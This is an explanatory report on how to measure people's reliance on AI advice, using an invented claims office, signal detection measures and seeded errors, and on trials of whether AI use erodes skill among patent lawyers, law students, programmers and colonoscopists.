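Accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgment. The claims reviewer now accepts the AI's answer in 76 of the 120 disagreements. If she chose those 76 at random, she would be right in 76% of all cases. If she accepted more, still at random, her accuracy would rise towards 80%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises research on AI advice for often confusing how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

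Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well someone tells right advice from wrong advice. Bias, in this theory, is how readily she accepts advice of either kind. Let *H* be the share of right advice she accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice she accepts, counting only disagreements:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

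bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the reviewer, *H* is 0.75 and *F* is 0.40 (one minus her self-reliance). Her sensitivity is 0.67 + 0.25, or about 0.93. It would be 0 if she accepted wrong advice as often as right advice. Her bias is about −0.21, which is negative because she leans towards accepting.

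Suppose the office tells her to trust the AI more, and her sensitivity stays the same. Since the AI is right in two-thirds of their disagreements, some extra trust would help. At the best level of trust, she would accept 89% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice, and her overall accuracy would rise from 81% to 81.6%. Trusting the AI more than that would lower her accuracy. If she instead doubled her sensitivity, her accuracy would reach about 85%.

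These calculations assume that her impressions of right and wrong advice follow two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true. The formula also can't be used for the new hire, because *z* is infinite when someone accepts everything.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers caution that the gain in appropriate reliance isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

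### What each kind of mistake costs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar split but measures each part by how much it lowers performance. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the person and the AI does better overall. In the claims office, that is the AI's 80%. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks one of them. If the files always contain enough information to show who is right, the benchmark is 90%. The ten-point difference is the most that anyone could gain over the baseline by choosing between the two answers.

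They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The reviewer goes with the AI in 76 of 120 disagreements (63%), and the ideal is 80 (67%). By this definition she relies on the AI slightly too little, even though she accepted wrong advice 16 times.

A rational decision-maker who had to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the reviewer does, but could choose the cases, would accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations and reject all 40 wrong ones. That gives 356 correct decisions in total, or 89%. The one-point drop from 90% is the reviewer's reliance loss, the accuracy she loses by accepting too often or too rarely. The other eight points, from 89% to her actual 81%, are her discrimination loss, the accuracy she loses by accepting in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both as fractions of the ten points available.

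| | Reviewer | New hire who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 63% | 100% |
| Best accuracy possible at that level | 89% | 80% |
| Actual accuracy | 81% | 80% |
| Reliance loss | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0 |

The new hire and the reviewer are almost equally accurate but need different help. The new hire has to learn that the AI is sometimes wrong, while the reviewer already knows this and needs to get better at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

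Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers, so the experiment had little chance of finding complementarity however well people used the AI.

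The benchmark is hard to calculate. If nothing in a file shows whether the reviewer or the AI is right, even a perfect reasoner has to guess, and the true ceiling is below 90%. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range. For the upper end, they treat every case as unique, which in effect gives the decision-maker the answers. For the lower end, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. Their conclusions held at both ends, but an office with a few hundred cases might get a range too wide to show how much of a reviewer's discrimination loss she could have avoided.

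### When the advice is a number

A reviewer who estimates repair costs can also move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she first estimates $20,000, the AI suggests $30,000, and she settles on $25,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

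The weight shows how far she moved but not whether she should have. If the repair turns out to cost $29,000, she should have moved further, but if it costs $21,000, the advice made her estimate worse. Over many cases, we can compare her average weight with the best weight. If neither she nor the AI is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI is her error variance divided by the sum of both variances. With typical errors of $8,000 for her and $4,000 for the AI, that is 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.8, so an average weight of 0.5 would be too low.

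Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. One reviewer might always move halfway to the AI's figure, while another adopts it for half the claims and ignores it for the rest. Both average 0.5, but only the second might be telling good advice from bad. The measure is also erratic when the reviewer's first estimate is close to the AI's. If a reviewer first estimates $29,900, the AI estimates $30,000 and the reviewer settles on $30,200, the weight is 3.

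Neither approach works well for written drafts. A person may keep one paragraph of an AI's letter, rewrite another and delete a third, and there may be no single right letter to compare the result with. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI of this kind.

### What the ratios leave out

The two ratios ignore cases in which the person and the AI agree, because the office can't tell whether the reviewer relied on the advice or on her own judgment. But 40 of her 76 errors are in those cases. An older way of measuring reliance includes them, and by that method she followed 300 of 320 right recommendations (94%) and 56 of 80 wrong ones (70%). In 40 of those 56 cases she had already made the same mistake by herself, so the 70% makes her look more gullible than she was. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten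 used the older method and ten used the newer ratios, so a reader has to check which one a published rate of over-reliance uses.

An AI can also do harm by agreeing with a person's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, describes an experiment in which an AI's estimate of how much of a tissue sample was tumour matched a pathologist's flawed estimate and so reinforced the error. The experimenters called this false confirmation, and neither ratio measures it.

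Asking people for a first answer may change how they treat the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have become attached to their first answers, which could explain why they so rarely accepted correct advice. In the trial of clinicians who gave their diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's, final accuracy didn't differ significantly. But accuracy could stay the same if people accepted less good advice and less bad advice, so the trial doesn't show whether giving a first answer changes how people treat advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead using cases that people decided without AI to predict what they would have answered. This avoids disturbing the work but replaces each person's real first answer with a guess.

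The ratios also depend on which mistakes the AI makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay people diagnosed fictional patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. Each participant used two AI systems, one of which was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers chose the patients so that each system was right about 30 of 60 patients.

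| | Balanced AI | AI that over-diagnosed dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe. Many probably noticed that the second system diagnosed dengue too often and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. Their higher self-reliance therefore doesn't mean they had become better judges of advice. Their first answers also drifted towards dengue as they used that system, which suggests that a first answer isn't a pure measure of what someone would have decided without AI.

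A reviewer who follows the best strategy will still have different ratios with different AI systems. For a reviewer with the sensitivity of 0.93 from the earlier example, the best strategy gives an AI reliance of 0.89 and a self-reliance of 0.39 when the AI is right in 80 of 120 disagreements. When the AI is right in only 40 of the 120, the best strategy gives an AI reliance of 0.39 and a self-reliance of 0.89. An office that replaces its AI can therefore expect its reviewers' ratios to change even if their judgment stays the same.

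The reviewer's self-reliance score is also imprecise because it rests on few cases. She decided 400 claims, but only 40 count toward her score of 0.60, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Most of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the task. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers research on AI explanations, suggests that the choice of participants matters. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four didn't. All four had tested experts on tasks like their own. Three of the nine had also tested such experts, but their evidence for the bias was much weaker. Online workers paid by the task have little reason to check an AI's answer carefully.

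In medicine, though, professionals have made serious mistakes after wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. The important question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with the AI, the experts changed their answer to this question to match the AI's only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

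The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). This understates how susceptible the experts were, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or agreed with them. To calculate one minus relative self-reliance, the 38 would be divided by only the cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists were given a suggestion for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

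| Radiologists | Correct ratings after right suggestions | Correct ratings after wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The study compared their accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap could be because the right suggestions helped. Their self-reliance can't be calculated without knowing their first answers. A product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long, so radiologists might treat suggestions from a product in actual use differently.

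*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, did have a baseline. It reports that wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below that baseline, while right advice helped them greatly. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit physicians got from using an AI to diagnose rare blood diseases.

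Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow bad advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

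The effort required also affects whether people correct bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. If a reviewer in the claims office can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, her ratios will reflect the software's design as well as her judgment.

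### Planting mistakes

Airports have long had to test security screeners for mistakes that rarely occur. A screener may never see a real bomb, so her record on real bags can't show whether she would spot one. Airports therefore use software that inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. If she flags the inserted image, the software displays a message that it was a test, and if she lets it through, the software records a miss. Ordinary bags that she stops for no good reason count as false alarms, so the airport can estimate both her sensitivity and her bias.

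A seeded error applies the same idea to advice. The claims office might take a correct recommendation, such as refusing a claim because the policy expired a week before the storm, and change it to "pay". If the reviewer accepts it, a colleague corrects the decision before it reaches the customer. The office knows the right answer in advance, so it can tell whether the reviewer was right without waiting for an appeal or paying a panel of experts.

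Seeding errors becomes more useful as AI improves. Over 400 claims, an AI that is right 80% of the time makes 80 mistakes, but one that is right 99% of the time makes about four. If the reviewer catches two of those four, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. If she catches 20 of 40 seeded errors, the range narrows to between 34% and 66%. Self-reliance is even harder to measure, because it counts only the AI's mistakes on claims that she got right at first. If those are half of the AI's mistakes, as in the earlier example, she would have to decide 8,000 claims with the more accurate AI to produce 40 such cases, which would take 40 weeks at 200 claims a week.

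Rare mistakes are also easier to miss. In laboratory experiments where people search pictures for a target, they miss a larger share of targets when few pictures contain one. They stop searching sooner and are more willing to say that nothing is there. A reviewer who has seen 99 good recommendations in a row has good reason to expect another, so she may stop checking even if she could still recognise a bad one.

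Accepting nearly everything can be good judgment when the AI is right 99% of the time. Suppose the reviewer would still get 280 of the 400 claims right on her own, including two of the four that the AI gets wrong. If she kept her old ratios of 0.75 and 0.60, she would reject about 25 right recommendations for every wrong one she caught, and her accuracy would be 92%, lower than the AI's. She should override the AI only when she has strong evidence that it is wrong, but a low override rate doesn't show whether she looked for that evidence. Seeded errors can show whether a reviewer checks recommendations before accepting them.

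The result depends on which errors the office plants. Anyone who opens the file can easily spot an expired policy, but an AI's real mistakes may be plausible misreadings of ambiguous evidence, so a reviewer could catch every planted error and still miss most of the real ones. Planting many errors also changes the test conditions, because a reviewer will be more alert when one in ten claims contains an error than when one in a hundred does. The office has to count the correct recommendations she rejects too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

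## What have trials found when the AI is taken away?

A reviewer who catches every planted error in the AI's recommendations might still struggle to decide a claim from scratch. To measure how well people work unaided after using an AI, researchers randomly assign some people to use one for a while, then take it away and give everyone the same task. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference on the final task is an effect of having used the AI. In the invented claims office, researchers would compare the AI users' unaided score of 75% or 64% with the comparison group's 72%.

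How long people use the AI determines what a trial can detect. An hour is long enough for someone to learn less than she would have without it, but far too short for her to lose a skill she has practised for years. The delay between losing the AI and taking the test also matters. On her first morning without it, a reviewer may score badly only because she has forgotten where to look things up. After a month, unaided practice may have repaired any damage the AI did.

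The result can also depend on which skill is tested, since people who spend months correcting AI drafts may get worse at writing but better at checking. The marking scheme can mislead too. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter issue on AI and work, describes a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University. ChatGPT raised their scores on a business case by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Training in causal reasoning made their ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores, so anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the training did harm.

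Dropout can hide a loss completely. Suppose 40 reviewers in the claims office use the AI for six months. Tested without it, 30 of them would score 72%, and the other ten, who have come to rely on it, would score 56%. Their average would be 68%, four points below the comparison group. But if those ten skip the test, the remaining 30 average 72% and the results show no loss. This could easily happen, since many programmers in METR's second experiment held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. People used to an AI may also be more tempted to use it in a test that forbids it, which would hide a loss too.

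*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital with four groups of medical novices learning to diagnose cancer. One group had AI during training, one during the later task, one during both, and one during neither. Comparing the two groups that did the later task without AI shows how training with AI affects unaided skill. Comparing the other two shows whether people who trained with an AI are better at working with one, which a trial with only two groups can't show.

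### Three months with patent lawyers

In September 2026, the MIT economist David Autor, Tanya Rodchenko of Google and five co-authors published *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It reports a trial in which practising patent lawyers used AI in their work for months and took a test without it, with experts scoring blind.

According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, the researchers invited 24 US law firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. These firms put forward 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introduction to the trial. Within each firm, the researchers split the lawyers into a more experienced half and a less experienced half, then randomly assigned two lawyers to the AI group for each one in the comparison group. This gave 90 lawyers with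 AI and 43 without.

The AI group used InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, insert text to fit the context, comment on a draft, and check it for inconsistencies. They could use it in their daily work as well as in the drafting exercises. They also received training materials and a library of prompts for patent drafting, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tool and the training. The comparison group kept using its existing legal software.

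Everyone then did three exercises based on invented cases.

| Exercise | Who could use AI | Finished, AI group | Finished, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft part of a patent, day 10 | AI group only | 70 of 90 | 35 of 43 |
| Draft part of a harder patent, day 90 | AI group only | 67 of 90 | 31 of 43 |
| Correct a flawed draft, day 90 | Nobody | 62 of 90 | 29 of 43 |

For the drafting exercises, lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings and had to write a description of the invention and five to seven claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. For the last exercise, they had to correct an AI-written draft that contained many errors of substance and style, and write five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers check each other's work for "patent profanity", words such as "must" or "essential" that can needlessly narrow an inventor's rights.

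Six lawyers from a separate firm did the scoring. Two of them, chosen at random, read each submission without knowing which group it came from and gave it one to five points on each of five criteria:

- **Enforceability:** whether the inventor could defend the patent in court.
- **Technical accuracy:** whether the text describes the invention correctly.
- **Strategic ambiguity:** whether the claims are as broad and flexible as the patent office's rules allow.
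- **Completeness:** whether anything is missing or inconsistent.
- **Clarity:** whether the text is easy to follow.

Strategic ambiguity would be a fault in most writing, so a grader without legal training might well have marked it down. The two raters' scores correlated between 0.47 and 0.59, which gives their average a reliability of roughly 0.64 to 0.74 by the formula used earlier.

With the AI, drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's on day 10 and 0.38 higher on day 90. The day 10 gain is equivalent to moving up about ten places in a ranking of 100 lawyers who worked without AI. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved the most. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that lawyers using the AI estimated they saved about ten minutes on a task that otherwise took 112, and that there was no conclusive saving by day 90.

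On the unaided exercise, the AI group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, according to The Signal. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than their counterparts. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Rodchenko, reports that more of them got high scores and more got low ones. The juniors, whose work had improved most with the AI, therefore seem to have kept the least of the improvement.

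### How far to trust the result

The average gain is evidence against the idea that three months of AI use damages professional judgment. The contrast between seniors and juniors has attracted more attention, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Only 24 juniors finished the unaided exercise, 17 from the AI group and seven from the comparison group. That leaves 67 seniors, 45 with AI and 22 without. If scores vary about as much in each group, the margin of error in standard deviations is roughly:

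margin = 2 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The margin of error for the juniors is about 0.9 either way, so the true effect on them could be a gain twice as large as the seniors' or an equally large loss. The margin for the seniors is about 0.5, so their gain is also uncertain. The margin for the difference between seniors and juniors is about 1.0, more than twice the observed difference of 0.45. A statistical model that allows for differences between firms could narrow these margins, but it can't make up for having only seven people in a group.

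The wider spread among juniors has the same weakness. With groups of 17 and 7, a standard test could rule out chance only if one group's scores were more than twice as spread out as the other's. A law firm could reasonably treat the junior result as a warning and test its own juniors, but the result is too weak to show that AI teaches only people who are already experts.

Almost a third of the lawyers didn't finish, but this is less of a concern because the share was nearly the same in both groups (31% with AI and 33% without). Few of them avoided the unaided exercise in particular. Of those who completed the second draft, five in the AI group and two in the comparison group didn't complete the review. Different kinds of people may still have left each group, but for the average gain to disappear, the AI group's dropouts would have had to score much lower than the comparison group's, by about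 0.7 standard deviations.

The trial also changed after registration. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, planned for up to 350 lawyers, with review exercises at the beginning and end, but the trial had 133 lawyers and only the final exercise. An early review would have let the researchers measure how much each lawyer improved, which is usually more precise than comparing two groups once. Without it, we can still infer from the random assignment that the AI group gained relative to the comparison group, but we can't tell whether the AI group's skill rose or the comparison group's fell.

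The public version of the plan mentions junior and expert lawyers but doesn't give the number of years that separates them. Park reports that the seven-year line is an industry convention suggested by Google's in-house lawyers. With so few juniors, moving the line by a year or two might change the result. The plan also included a second study, in which Google's patent lawyers would compare real patents from before and after the firms adopted the tool. The results above come from the invented cases.

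Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and its lawyers helped write the marking scheme. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that six of the seven authors work for Google and that the participating firms had patent-drafting relationships with the company. The registered plan lists "Google product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the comparison group.

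Blind scoring by an outside firm limits how much this could have affected the marks, and a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to have chosen the finding about juniors. But blind scoring can't correct for differences in effort. The lawyers knew whether they had the AI, and those who had it may have tried harder in a trial run by an important client.

### Law students who used AI first

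Nicholas Bednar and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested shorter use of AI. Law students who had used AI to make sense of legal sources did better when they had to apply those sources without it, although the researchers had expected them to do worse.

*Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers' article in the National Law Review, describes an experiment in which students synthesised a set of legal materials, applied them to a client's problem in a memo, and then revised the memo. The AI group could use AI for the synthesis and the revision, while the comparison group could use it only for the revision. Neither group could use it to write the memo, so that stage was the unaided test. La Gaceta reports that there were 91 students, all in their second or third year, and Midwest Frontier AI identifies the system as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

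AI improved the students' performance on the synthesis by roughly 50% to 70%, and they finished it sooner. When they then wrote memos without any help, they did better than the comparison group, and the researchers found no sign that they understood the material less well.

The students who had used AI started the memo with a better synthesis of the law, which could explain why they wrote better memos even if their legal reasoning had not improved. National Law Review favours this explanation. The AI users may also have been less tired when they began the memo. To find out whether their reasoning had improved, the researchers would need to give the students an unrelated legal problem with new sources.

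When everyone used AI to improve their memo in the revision stage, the weaker memos got better, but many of the strongest got worse. Bednar and colleagues suggest that the AI can displace or dilute careful reasoning. That is plausible, because a student with a sharp argument may accept smoother sentences that make it less precise.

Part of the pattern could instead be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. A memo can get a very high grade partly because the grader was generous. If grades have a reliability of 0.7, a group of memos that scored ten points above average would be expected to score only seven above average if other graders marked them again, unchanged. Weak memos would appear to improve for the same reason. Every student revised with AI, so there was no group revising alone to show how much of the change would have happened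 anyway.

### Programmers who learned less

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. The 52 participants, most of them junior engineers, already programmed regularly in Python. They were given two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and it could write the correct code for them. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and the half who had the assistant did worse.

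The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs most when supervising an AI. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

By this report's definitions, this is lost learning rather than a loss of existing skill, because neither group knew Trio beforehand. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library worked. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have lasted or whether the AI users would have caught up once they needed Trio for a real project.

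Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | Under 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over more and more | 4 | Under 40% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | Under 40% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 65% or more |
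| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

People who had the AI write everything were the fastest. Those who asked it only about concepts were second fastest, even though they hit many errors and had to fix them alone. An employer might therefore conclude that staff should ask the AI about concepts, since this seems to preserve learning without slowing them down much.

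The trial doesn't establish that the way participants used the AI affected their quiz scores. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had an AI, but participants chose how to use it. Someone who found Trio confusing may have handed the work to the AI for that reason, and would have done badly on the quiz with any tool. Curious people may ask more questions and also remember more. Some of the patterns of use are also based on only two or three people.

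Even thoughtful use of the AI may have reduced learning. The 12 people in the better patterns of AI use scored about as well as the programmers who had no AI, who averaged 67%. But those 12 were the more successful half of the AI group, and the more successful half of the no-AI group must have averaged above 67%. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that only answers questions about concepts or to one that also writes code.

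### Help that leaves nothing behind

An AI can also let people do something new without teaching them how. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Emma Wiles and colleagues (2024) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual work. Those with ChatGPT did far better than those without it, but their advantage was gone when they later had to answer questions without the tool.

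These consultants depended on the AI but were not deskilled, since they had never been data scientists. This dependence may be acceptable to a firm that needs a consultant to clean up a dataset twice a year. It is riskier if her manager sees the finished analysis and concludes that she can now judge whether someone else's analysis is sound.

In a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave Turkish high-school students either an ordinary chatbot or a version that offered hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. Both versions improved the students' practice work in mathematics. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practised without a chatbot, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as students who had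 practised without one.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* similarly compares chess students who get tips at key moments with students who can also ask for help whenever they like. It warns that help on demand can reduce practice and long-term improvement, even when learners know it harms them. If so, just telling staff to use the AI thoughtfully may not change much.

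### Why the results differ

| People | Time with AI | What the AI helped with | Unaided test | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 patent lawyers (91 finished) | Three months | Drafting patents | Correcting a flawed patent draft | Better on average, mainly among seniors |
| 91 law students | One task | Synthesising legal sources | Applying those sources to a client's problem | Better |
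| 52 programmers | Less than an hour | Writing code with a new library | Quiz on the library | Worse (50% against 67%) |
| Consultants | Hours | Data-science tasks | Questions about data science | No better |
| High-school students | A few lessons | Practising mathematics | Mathematics exam | Worse with a chatbot, similar with hints |

Prior expertise explains some of the differences in the table. Experienced lawyers gained, while programmers new to a library and students new to a topic learned less than they would have without AI. The Signal reports that Autor and colleagues interpret their results to mean that people may need expertise before they can turn AI help into lasting skill. A senior lawyer can see why the AI's wording is better or worse than hers, whereas a junior may simply accept it. The programming result suggests that the expertise would have to be quite specific, because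 the programmers knew Python well and still learned less about Trio.

But the law students don't fit this pattern, because they were working on an unfamiliar subject and did better after using AI. The people in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) don't fit it either. Those who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it than those who had practised alone. And the strongest evidence for the role of expertise, the difference between senior and junior patent lawyers, depends on those seven juniors in the comparison group.

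How people use AI is hard to separate from their expertise. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated the task, copied the answer and checked only its surface. If experts learn more from AI, it could be because they know more or because they use it differently, and observing them isn't enough to determine which.

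The experiment with Turkish students gives better evidence that the form of help matters, because it assigned the chatbots at random. It doesn't show that the form of help explains the gap between junior and senior lawyers. A law firm could test that by randomly giving each junior and senior lawyer either a tool that writes claims or one that only criticises claims the lawyer has written. If juniors learned less than seniors only from the tool that writes claims, the gap would more likely be due to how they use AI. If they learned less from both tools, it would more likely be due to their lack of expertise.

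Ma and colleagues found that people who used the more careful styles of working, which preserved their understanding, tended to complete less of the task. An employer who sets the same output targets for everyone may therefore push juniors towards the style that teaches them least.

The tests also measured different skills, which may explain more of the disagreement than either expertise or style. Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of how Trio works, which is exactly what the AI had been supplying. Autor and colleagues had lawyers correct an AI-written draft without AI help. The lawyers in the AI group had spent three months drafting with an AI, which presumably meant reading and correcting a great deal of AI text. They may have become better at spotting the kinds of mistakes an AI makes, but slower or worse at writing a claim from a blank page. Nobody asked them to draft without AI at the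 end, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The same point could also explain the seniors' advantage. According to Park, the researchers describe the review exercise as close to the judgment work that senior lawyers normally do without AI. Juniors spend more of their time drafting. If the exercise had been to draft a patent without AI, the seniors might have shown no gain, and the juniors might have shown a gain or a loss. Testing both skills in both groups would be far more informative than running a larger version of the same trial.

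Better materials are a good explanation for the law students' results but not for the lawyers', who all received the same flawed draft and had no earlier AI work to build on. Lira and colleagues' experiment is an intermediate case. In one part, people who only read an AI-written cover letter later performed as well as people who had practised with the AI. They remembered a good example when they did the next task, whereas the law students could bring a good written synthesis to theirs.

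Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the notes. Before writing the memo, half the students who had worked alone would receive an AI user's synthesis, and half the AI users would receive one written without AI. If the better notes help both groups, the benefit is in the notes. If the AI users still write better memos with someone else's poorer notes, they have learned something. The result would help a firm decide what to do with a junior employee who reads AI summaries all day. She will need a good summary every time if the benefit is in the notes, but will eventually be able to write one herself if she is learning.

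## Does judgment fade over months of ordinary work with AI, and does it matter?

The patent lawyers worked on invented cases for three months. Workplace records can track people over years of work with real patients or customers, so they can show slow changes that a trial would miss. But these records usually lack random assignment, so they also reflect anything else that changed in the same months, such as staffing or the mix of customers.

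The most widely discussed record of this kind comes from colonoscopy. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

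In late 2021, four Polish centres joined a trial of an AI that draws a box around suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these unassisted examinations with ones the same doctors had done in the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The study excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

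| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) across the 1,443 examinations without AI. It fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

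If the AI caused this fall, we should also read other trials differently. Someone looking only at the later months would conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 points, although both later rates are below the original 28.4%. The claims office had the same problem in result B, where the AI looked more useful because the reviewers had become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

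### What else could explain the fall

Recorded changes in the patients explain little of the fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the rate by six percentage points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

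The centres hadn't recorded why 37% of the patients came, so the researchers couldn't fully adjust for the reason for the visit. This matters because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed-up appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients.

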